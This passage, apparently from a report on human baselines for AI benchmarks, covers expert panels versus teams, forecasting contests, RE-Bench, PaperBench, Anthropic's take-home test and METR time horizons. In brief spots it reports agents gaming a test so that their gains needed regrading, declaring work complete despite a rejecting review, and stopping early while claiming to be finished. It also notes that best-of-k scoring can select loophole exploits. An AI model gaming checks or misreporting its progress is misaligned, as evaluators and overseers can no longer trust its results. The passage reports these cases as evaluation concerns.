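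Too little effort is harder to rule out. In the FrontierMath competition, a team of four or five had 18 to 22.5 hours of combined working time for 23 problems, which is less than an hour per problem. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The teams may have barely looked at some of the 15 problems none of them solved.

If a panel fails a question but a model reaches the recorded answer in five attempts out of five, the question is almost certainly solvable, and the panel lacked knowledge, time or members. One success in five is weaker evidence, because a model asked to name an organ, for example, has few enough options to guess the right one. Anthropic acknowledges that when neither people nor models succeed, nobody can be certain whether the question is impossible or just extremely hard. An evaluator who reports that a model solved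 what experts could not should therefore also report how many experts tried each question and for how long.

### ARC-AGI's rule for human-solvable tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, avoids this ambiguity by removing or reworking the tasks that people fail. Its tests are meant to be easy for ordinary people, so the panels come from the general public. In the first version, solvers had to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. *H-ARC* (2024) found that for 98.8% of these tasks, at least one of about ten people recruited online could solve the task, and for over 90%, at least three could.

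ARC Prize included a task in the second version of its benchmark only if at least two people solved it in two attempts or fewer. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. Requiring two solvers gives some protection against lucky successes. If ten testers each had a 10% chance of solving a task, it would pass about 26% of the time, compared with 65% if one solver were enough.

By this rule, people can score 100% as a group even if no individual comes close. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, tested 407 people, who solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. That figure also depends on the counting method, because the researchers counted any look at a task longer than five seconds as an attempt. The median time on an attempted grid was 2.3 minutes, so some failures may come from people who gave up quickly.

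Pooling makes a group of programs look stronger too. In a 2020 contest on the first version of ARC-AGI, the best entry solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but 49% of the tasks were solved by at least one entry. Most of the successful entries searched through large numbers of possible programs, so Chollet and colleagues concluded that brute force might solve nearly half of the tasks without the kind of reasoning they were supposed to measure.

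The third version, released in 2026, replaces grids with small games that come without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people try each game, and at least two must complete every level the first time they see it. Games that fail this test go back to their developers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. The any-solver score for these games is 100%, even though people completed only 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten players finished one game, but only two of 12 finished another and two of 14 finished a third.

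ARC Prize scores models on the games by how many actions they take, rather than against that 100%. For each level, it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the person took ten gets 1%. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player for this comparison, but switched to the median player after finding that one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably tight standard.

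In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median covers only the people who completed the level, and participants often didn't finish the game, so it is a higher standard than the typical participant's performance.

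## Do experts who work together beat the best of them?

A team gets credit for one member's right answer only if the others agree to submit it, unlike a panel with an any-solver score. Anyone who uses a team baseline therefore assumes that working together helps people more than it hinders them. Psychologists have tested this assumption for more than a century, and their results depend heavily on the kind of task.

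### Process loss

Most of this research uses an account that the psychologist Ivan Steiner published in 1972. A group's potential is what its members would achieve if it combined their separate efforts perfectly. Process loss is the gap between that potential and what the group does achieve. As Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, explain, later researchers added a term for process gains, because people sometimes do better together than their separate efforts would predict:

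actual performance = potential − process losses + process gains

A group's potential depends on the kind of task.

| Kind of task | What the group needs | Potential | Effect of adding members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, such as listing ideas | Everyone's contribution | The members' results added together | Rises steadily |
| Disjunctive, such as solving a problem | One right answer, which the group must then choose | The best member's result | Rises by less each time |
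| Conjunctive, such as climbing on one rope | Success by every member | The weakest member's result | Falls |

Steiner also distinguished tasks that a group can divide from tasks that it can't. If the strongest climbers go ahead and fix ropes on the hard passages, the party can do better than its weakest member would alone. A group can usually divide a long technical project, since a chemist and an engineer can each take the part they know.

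On a test with many questions, "the best member" can mean the person with the highest total score or, for each question, whoever gets it right. Steiner's potential is based on the second meaning, so for a disjunctive test it equals the any-solver score. In the earlier example, five experts each solve 30% of the questions independently, and their any-solver score is 83%. If they scored 50% as a team, they would beat the highest individual score by 20 points but fall 33 points short of their potential. A researcher could correctly report either that the group beat its best member or that it suffered heavy process loss.

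In a 1982 review of experiments, Hill separately compared groups with single individuals, with the most competent of several people working alone, with those people's pooled answers, and with mathematical models of what a group should achieve. Hill concentrated on experiments that randomly assigned people to work alone or together, because otherwise the groups might simply contain better people. The review found support for Steiner's account of process loss and some evidence of process gain.

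### A puzzle on which groups of three win

Groups did especially well on a code-breaking puzzle in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues, 2006). Ten letters stand for ten numbers, and the solver has to work out which is which. On each trial, the solver proposes an equation in letters and receives the answer in letters. For example, if the answer to A + A is A, then A must be 0. The solver then proposes a hypothesis about the code and learns whether it is right.

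People worked on two of these problems, either alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. These groups also beat the pairs, but did not differ from one another in performance. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found that groups of three also beat both pairs and the best individuals at cryptarithmetic, puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum.

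These are process gains, since the groups did better than the best of the same number of people working separately. The puzzle makes this easier because members can build on one another's partial deductions and prove correct ones to the rest. Laughlin and colleagues concluded that three people are necessary and sufficient to beat the best individuals on problems of this kind. The Psychologist reported that they also called for research on whether the same holds for other tasks.

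### How a team misses an answer that one member has

Many groups fall short of their best member because they don't recognise who is right. In a 1954 study that Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe, the psychologist Paul Torrance gave a problem to US Air Force crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. About a tenth of crews failed to choose the right answer when the pilot had it before the discussion, compared with a third when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

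Losses of this size would change a baseline substantially. Suppose the five experts with an any-solver score of 83% worked as a team and chose the right answer 90% of the time when at least one of them had it. They would score about 75%. If they chose it only two-thirds of the time, they would score about 55%. A model that scored 65% would be below the team's score in the first case and above it in the second, although the experts know the same things in both.

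A team can also fail when no member has the whole answer. Psychologists study this with tasks called hidden profiles. Suppose three people are choosing between candidates A, B and C. A has three advantages and two disadvantages, while B and C each have two advantages and three disadvantages, so A is the best choice. Every member knows both of A's disadvantages but only one of its advantages. For B and C, every member knows both advantages of each but only one disadvantage. A therefore looks worst to each member, even though they could see that it is best if they pooled what they know.

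Most groups fail to solve hidden profiles. They tend to bargain over their initial preferences, and they talk more about facts everyone knows than about facts only one person knows, and find the shared facts more credible. A team of specialists has a similar problem whenever the solution depends on something only the virologist or only the engineer knows.

Working together can also make people too confident. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller found that people who made a judgement with a partner were more confident in it and took less outside advice, which cancelled the pair's advantage over an individual.

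Professionals also suffer these losses. *Effort and Performance* cites studies in which mutual funds run by teams did no better than funds run by individuals, and sometimes did worse. Fund managers do difficult work over long periods, but unlike the puzzle solvers, who could prove a deduction on the spot, they can't prove in a meeting which investment will do best.

How much a team baseline exceeds an individual one therefore depends on how easily the members can check an answer. If SecureBio tests virologists as a team, they could fall well below their any-solver score, because a member with the right answer may be unable to prove it to a more senior or more confident colleague.

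### Pooled diagnoses

Evaluators can avoid the problems of discussion by combining answers that experts gave separately. Medicine has the largest tests of this. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each of the 2,069 users worked alone and gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. To combine a group's lists, the researchers gave each user's first diagnosis a weight of 1, the second ½ and the third ⅓, then added up the weights. They counted the combined list as correct if its top three included a diagnosis that the case's author had given.

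| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One user, on average | 62.5% |
| Two users, pooled | about 75% |
| Five users, pooled | about 80% |
| Nine users, pooled | 85.6% |
| One specialist, on cases in their own specialty | 66.3% |
| Two non-specialists, pooled, on those cases | 77.7% |
| Nine non-specialists, pooled, on those cases | 85.5% |

More than half of the gain came from adding the second person. Part of the gain could come from the scoring, because a user who listed only one diagnosis had one chance to be right, while the pooled list had three. But when the comparison used only one diagnosis from each user and one from the group, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points.

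Barnett and colleagues compared groups with the average individual, so their results don't show that a group beats its best member. They could hardly have identified the best member, since 36% of users solved only one case. The groups also didn't work as teams, because nobody discussed a case. The study is good evidence that pooling a few separate answers gives evaluators a much stronger baseline than relying on one specialist.

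*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in 2,133 cases from the platform, with each extra physician adding less than the one before. It also tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The models' pooled answers beat 85% of the physicians, yet adding physicians to the models still raised accuracy. When a model missed the right diagnosis altogether, an individual physician listed it in 30–38% of cases, so physicians and models were making different mistakes. Today's models are far stronger, so physicians may now correct fewer of their errors, but a model's lead over individual physicians still doesn't show how much a panel could add.

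### Forecasting panels against AI

Researchers have compared AI with groups of skilled people most regularly in forecasting. The human baseline in ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Some ForecastBench questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

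In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no model had done before. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on data questions in May.

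The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer models, and it says this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their views. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it's right that ForecastBench does not compare models with a team. Good Judgment cites randomised trials from the earlier Good Judgment Project in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

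A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that it is unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median forecast of many people. This is less of a problem for Cassi, now the best system, because it combines forecasts from several models.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price and can score well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that by 11 August, after allowing for the number of tests, none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had clearly beaten the price they were given. The superforecaster median and one of Cassi's systems came closest. Equal scores on these questions could mean that both judge events equally well, or that neither adds much to the price.

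Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, keeps its human baseline current by running a new contest each season. Its ten Pro Forecasters have three days for each question. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, but each submits a separate forecast, so the group is between a panel and a team. Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and does the same for the ten best AI bots. It chooses those bots by their results on other questions, so that none is selected for being lucky on the questions used to compare bots with Pros.

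The bot team's score on a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots score about −22. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
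| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots have nearly caught up with the Pros. In the latest score, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros' lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Ranked individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. These rankings probably overstate the individual Pros' ability, because each could read the others' forecasts and reasoning before settling on a number, while the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts.

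De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the open Metaculus Cup in late August, including first. By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. He thinks it is still unclear how well they handle other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

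The contests also show that a larger group isn't always better. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while groups of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger groups did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer contest, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

### Building a team baseline

None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of expert teams with their own members working alone on technical tasks that take days. The mathematicians in the FrontierMath competition worked in teams for a few hours, but they weren't also scored individually, so their results can't show what teamwork added. Evaluators therefore have to base their design rules on evidence from easier tasks.

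The evidence for teams of three comes from short puzzles, solved mostly by students. Studies that pooled doctors' diagnoses support somewhat larger groups, with smaller gains from each extra member, but the doctors never had to agree on an answer. For questions that one person can answer, several teams of three to five are a better use of people than one large team, because a single team's result may depend on who is in it. On a long project, the number of specialisms the work requires should determine the team's size.

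Non-specialist doctors beat lone specialists when researchers pooled the non-specialists' answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In both cases, any member could attempt the whole task, so the results are a poor guide to projects that fail if one part fails. On such a project, a team without the right chemist may make no progress. Evaluators should therefore list the skills the project requires and recruit for each. This recommendation follows from Steiner's account of conjunctive tasks, but it still needs testing on expert teams.

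Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck argue that laboratory experiments underestimate how well groups perform, because they usually put strangers together at random for one or two tasks. They recommend giving groups several similar tasks so that members can learn to work together. A team baseline should include practice tasks before the scored ones, especially if it is meant to represent an established laboratory. This advice comes from general research on groups, so we can't tell from it how much practice a team of virologists would need.

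The order of testing also matters because of practice. Stern et al. (2017) review experiments in which people who had solved mathematical problems in a group later did better alone than people who had only worked alone. An evaluator who tests the team first and its members afterwards will overestimate the individuals, and so underestimate what the team added. Randomly assigning some people to work alone and others to work in teams avoids this.

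A shared written log of findings, failed attempts and open questions should help teams on long tasks, because hidden-profile experiments show how easily groups neglect what only one member knows. This is an inference from short decision tasks, and the size of the benefit on technical work is unknown. If members also record their own answers in the log before they talk, the evaluator can compute the any-solver score and compare it with the team's result. The comparison distinguishes a team that failed because nobody had the answer from one that discussed a correct answer and rejected it.

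## How does the comparison change when people get more time?

Most of the groups described so far worked for no more than a few hours, including the FrontierMath teams, who had 4.5 hours. Research and engineering projects take days or weeks, so an evaluator who wants a human baseline for them has to decide how much time to allow, and that choice can determine whether the humans or the AI score higher.

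### Scores as curves

On a task with a graded score, evaluators can save the work at intervals, score each saved version and plot the best score so far against the hours spent. An expert's curve on an unfamiliar project usually starts flat, because the expert is still reading, and climbs later. A model reads the same material in minutes, so its curve rises steeply at first. In the best-known comparisons, from 2024 and 2025, the model's curve then levelled off.

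A simple formula shows how two such curves cross. Let the score after t hours be C × (1 − e^(−(t−d)/τ)), where C is the highest score the contestant can reach, d is the time spent reading before the score moves, and τ sets how slowly the score approaches C. Suppose an expert has C = 80, d = 2 hours and τ = 10 hours, while a model has C = 40, no reading time and τ = 1 hour. The model leads by 35 to 0 after two hours and by 40 to 36 after eight. The expert passes it just before hour nine and leads by 76 to 40 after 32 hours. An evaluator who ended the test at eight hours would report a near tie, even though the expert can reach twice the model's highest score.

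Some benchmarks for AI agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) now use several time budgets for this reason. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data science test, tests each agent with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, on the grounds that producing a quick first solution and improving it are different capabilities.

### RE-Bench and its 32-hour figure

METR's RE-Bench (2024) was an early comparison of people and agents at several time budgets. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

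The tasks use different measures, so METR put them on one scale:

normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

The starting solution provided with the task scores 0, and the reference, a strong solution by a human expert, scores 1. If the starting program takes 300 seconds and the reference takes 100, a version that takes 150 seconds scores 0.75 on a linear scale.

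The best agents of 2024 were ahead of the experts at two hours, but the experts were ahead at eight hours and further ahead at 32.

The experts' 32-hour figure is the best score from four eight-hour attempts, usually by different people, and nobody worked for the full 32 hours. This makes it a panel score, like those for mathematics and bioinformatics. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the same calculation for a model. The company ran the model 24 times on each task, for two hours each. It then repeatedly drew 16 of those runs at random, which add up to 32 hours, and took the highest score in each draw.

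Taking the highest score assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best. This assumption is reasonable on most RE-Bench tasks, because a scoring function shows contestants how well they are doing. On one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score, so Google DeepMind used the average of the runs.

The method also assumes that several short attempts are a fair substitute for one long one. An expert with four days would start the second day knowing what failed on the first, whereas four experts would each spend their first hours reading the same code. In that respect, the best of four attempts understates what one person can do in 32 hours. It could also overstate it, since one expert may stick with a poor approach for all four days, while four experts are unlikely to make the same mistake.

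As with pass@k, the best result from several attempts doesn't show how reliable each contestant is. If an agent gets a good result in 10% of its two-hour runs, the chance of at least one good result in 16 runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. An expert who succeeds in 35% of eight-hour attempts has an 82% chance over four attempts. The two look almost equal at 32 hours, although the expert is much more likely to succeed on any one attempt.

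Agents have since caught up with the eight-hour baseline. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) counts a RE-Bench run as a success if it reaches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's published run logs, OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 7% of its runs, GPT-5 in 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, in 97%. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was still substantially below the company's alert threshold on five of the seven tasks, and Stanford's page lists that model's success rate as 35%.

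A model that reliably matches what the average expert achieves in a day has saturated this form of the test. The 97% doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat the best of four experts, or one expert with a full week, because a run that barely reaches the average counts the same as one that far exceeds it.

### Anthropic's performance-engineering test

Anthropic has a much larger set of human attempts, from a take-home test it has given to applicants for performance-engineering jobs since early 2024. More than 1,000 applicants have completed it. They get a working but slow program for a simulated computer chip and rewrite it to finish in as few clock cycles as possible. They may use AI tools.

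Hume, who designed the test, described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (January 2026) how successive Claude models overtook the applicants. The original time limit was four hours. By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone. Hume made the problem harder by starting it where Opus 4 had begun to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours because the longer test was delaying hiring by several weeks.

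Cutting the time limit from four hours to two probably hurt people more than it hurt models. Hume says people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If reading takes an hour under either limit, the cut reduced an applicant's working time from three hours to one.

Claude Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and matched the best human result by the end of the two-hour test. The person who set that result had relied heavily on Claude 4, so it was not a record for people working without AI. With unlimited time, the fastest human solution as of January 2026 was still substantially better than anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computing. The strongest entries without a time limit included complete programs for generating optimised code, which take too long to build in two hours.

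Anthropic then released the test publicly, and later models have done much better. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, a page for a community leaderboard, gives reference results for several of them.

| Contestant | Time | Clock cycles (fewer is better) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 | Hume |
| Best applicant within the limit | 2 hours | about 1,790 | Hume |
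| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 | Hume |
| Claude Opus 4.5, improved set-up | Many hours | 1,363 | Hume |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 hours | 1,990 | Paradigm |
| GLM 5.2, repeated improvement | 48 hours | 1,404 | Paradigm |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 | Paradigm |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 | Paradigm |
| Best person | Unlimited | Undisclosed, well below 1,363 | Hume |

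Claude Fable 5 needed 27% fewer cycles than the best Opus 4.5 run, so it has closed at least part of the gap. Anthropic has not disclosed the human record, so it is unknown whether the model has overtaken the best person. Mintlify's page on the test's benchmarks describes the record only as substantially better than 1,363 cycles. Paradigm's figures also come from single runs, and repeat runs may give different results.

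The starting points also differ, which makes Fable 5's result more impressive. Applicants taking the two-hour version began with a program that needed 18,532 cycles, while the public version begins at 147,734. Fable 5 had twice as long as the applicants but more work left to do.

### PaperBench's 48 hours

RE-Bench and Anthropic's test show contestants their score as they work, but *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) does not. OpenAI built the benchmark from 20 machine-learning papers. Contestants must write the code for each paper from scratch, run the experiments and reproduce the results without looking at the original authors' code. A language model grades the work against a rubric that contestants don't see, marking each small requirement as met or unmet. The researchers wrote the rubric with one of each paper's authors.

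For the human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three separate attempts at each. They chose papers they felt confident about, worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants. After one week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. Time when a participant's computer ran experiments unattended counted as working time.

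On the three papers that someone worked on for 48 hours, the human score was 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. Starace and colleagues noted that RE-Bench had shown the same pattern.

The comparison favours people because the human score follows the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over three runs. A best-of-three score for o1 would have narrowed the gap by an unknown amount. However, choosing the human leader after one week may have lowered the human score. Human scores rose late, so the researchers may have dropped someone who had read more carefully and would have finished first.

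Changing o1's set-up raised its score more than giving it extra time did. In the main experiment, on all 20 papers with a 12-hour limit, o1 scored 13.2% and often stopped early, reporting that it had finished or had met a problem it couldn't solve. When the researchers prevented it from ending the run and prompted it to work in small steps, it scored 24.4%. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reported that tripling the limit to 36 hours then raised the score to only 26%. The same change of set-up lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%, so if a model's score barely rises with time in one set-up, that is weak evidence of what it could do with more time.

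Newer PaperBench results use different set-ups and have no matching human score. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) tested a research agent called AiScientist with 24 hours and one graphics processor per paper. On one paper from the human baseline, about adapting a model while it is in use, AiScientist scored 32% with one underlying language model and 27% with another. The human attempt at that paper stopped at 24 hours, so the 41.4% human score doesn't include it. Since o1 is two years old, PaperBench's human baseline is better evidence of how people use 48 hours than of how they compare with current models.

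### What people and models do with extra time

People on these tasks spend much of their early time learning how someone else's work fits together. Kwa and colleagues measured how much this slows newcomers by giving real problems from METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained it. At that rate, a contractor does in an eight-hour day what a maintainer does in about half an hour to an hour and a half. A one-day baseline on unfamiliar code is therefore a poor guide to what an established team could do in a day. Letting baseliners study the code before the clock starts would bring their results closer to such a team's.

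Extra days also let people run experiments overnight and change direction when an approach fails. In Anthropic's test, most people conclude at some point that the chip's memory is too slow for further progress. Someone with enough time may find one of the ways round this. Opus 4.5 stopped at the same point during its two-hour run, and found a way round it only after Hume told it what cycle count was possible.

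Quitting early or sticking with a failed plan is still a common reason agents waste long time budgets. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents worked on research projects and could check their remaining time and money at any point. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, although its own automated reviewer had just rejected the paper. The other ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then never revised its approach, although it had 110 hours left. In *Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*, Yi had a similar problem with OpenAI's Codex, which reached 1,347 cycles but needed repeated messages telling it to keep going.

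When an agent does use the time, the benefit depends on whether it can learn from its attempts. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. Raising the time limit from 45 minutes to three hours lifted one agent's score from 0.184 to 0.541. The agent could only find out how hard a draft task was by running the other model on it, so more time allowed more useful trials. The group of tasks on which it scored lowest at 45 minutes improved the most, and a different group scored highest at three hours.

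A larger budget helped less in *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated versions of real laboratories. Each task's budget for experiments is a multiple of what an expert's solution used. When the researchers doubled the budget for eight failed runs of Claude Opus 5.5 that had nearly used up theirs, two succeeded. Three of the other six used less than 70% of the new budget, which suggests that they hadn't failed for lack of money.

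Another way to use a model's budget is to run several attempts in parallel. This helps when success depends on trying an unusual idea, but it helps less when every attempt meets the same obstacle. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Dmytro used Gemini 3 Pro to produce many variants of the program and select among them. The method reached 2,160 cycles in about half an hour for $3, then barely improved over the next two hours.

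Choosing the highest score can also select attempts that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Suppose 5% of runs find a loophole that gives a top score without solving the task. The chance that at least one of 16 runs finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. This is a practical concern with strong models. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes giving current models 100 million tokens (the units of text they read and write) to try to beat the speed record for training an image classifier. Fable cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat it. However, people had to regrade Fable's work because some of its other apparent gains came from gaming the test.

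### Matching the budgets

Evaluators can give people and models equal hours or equal money, or let each side continue until its score stops rising, and the choice can change which side scores higher.

Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and an AI agent costs $20 an hour, so a group of 20 agents working in parallel costs $400 an hour. The expert scores 40 after eight hours and would eventually reach 80. The single agent scores 30 after eight hours and 50 after 40 hours, and levels off at 55. The group scores 35 after two hours and 60 after eight hours, and levels off at 65.

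| Rule | Expert | One agent | Group of 20 agents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours (8 each) | 40 | 30 | 60 | Group of agents |
| Equal money ($800 each) | 40, after 8 hours | 50, after 40 hours | 35, after 2 hours | One agent |
| Each side's plateau | 80 | 55 | 65 | Expert |

The rule should depend on the evaluator's question. A rule of equal hours suits a threat with a deadline, such as an attack on a computer network that must happen before the owner repairs a known flaw. Those hours must be measured in clock time. RE-Bench instead adds up the hours of separate runs, and by that method the group of 20 would use up eight hours in 24 minutes.

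Giving people and models equal money is the natural rule for asking whether a company would replace its researchers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for automating AI research both include a cost limit of this kind. People do worst under this rule because model time is cheap. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed a programming task in 14 hours for $251, and that the test's makers estimated it would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At $100 an hour, $251 buys two and a half hours of a programmer's time. The model also wins on equal hours here, so the choice of rule matters mainly on tasks that the model can't yet finish.

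A full cost estimate should include computers, laboratory work and failed runs as well as wages and model use. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour o1 run on one paper cost $400 and that grading it cost another $66. If a score is the best of 16 runs, its cost should include all 16, even if the results show only the best one.

Comparing plateaus is most relevant to a patient, well-funded attacker, such as a state programme, because it shows what each side can achieve when time is not a constraint. It is also the hardest comparison to make. Few baseliners can work until they stop improving, and a model's apparent plateau may disappear when someone changes the prompt or a better model comes out. An evaluator can test for a plateau by doubling the budget and checking whether the score rises by more than the usual difference between runs. If it does, the contestant has not reached a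 plateau, and the evaluator should report the score as a lower bound.

Publishing the whole performance curve, with the cost at each point, avoids choosing one rule in advance. Saving the work after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours would be enough to show when the lead switches between people and models, and readers could apply the budget that fits the threat they have in mind.

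## What is done when tasks are too long for people to attempt?

Plotting a performance curve out to 32 hours requires people who will work for 32 hours, and few evaluators can pay for many of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time (2 × 50 × 32) and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models now attempt projects that would take an engineer weeks or months. For work of that length, evaluators usually estimate how long an expert would need.

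METR's time horizons are the best-known figures that depend on such estimates. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR calculates it from both measured and estimated human times, and a much larger share of the times are estimates for the longest tasks than for shorter ones.

### From human times to a time horizon

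Kwa and colleagues introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, and METR later applied the same method to a larger set of tasks. METR starts by paying people to do each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

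METR then takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. If three people finish in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 64, or 4 hours. The ordinary average would be 4.7 hours, because the slowest time raises it more. METR leaves out failed attempts, so a fourth person who gave up after ten hours would not change the result.

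Next, METR runs the AI agent six times on each task, scores the runs automatically and checks them for cheating. It then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success p on a task that takes people a time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

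Suppose t is in hours, α is 1.8 and β is 0.6. The time horizon is then 2³, or 8 hours. The curve predicts the model will succeed on 86% of one-hour tasks, 65% of four-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which would be about 1.6 hours for this model. A company that needed reliable work would care more about the 80% horizon.

The time horizon describes task difficulty, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its time horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

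A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is different, because each repair can reveal a new fault that only someone familiar with the earlier work can understand.

METR times people who are new to the code they work on, so it thinks its human times are probably longer than an expert would need in their day-to-day job. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelance contractor.

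### Few measured times above eight hours

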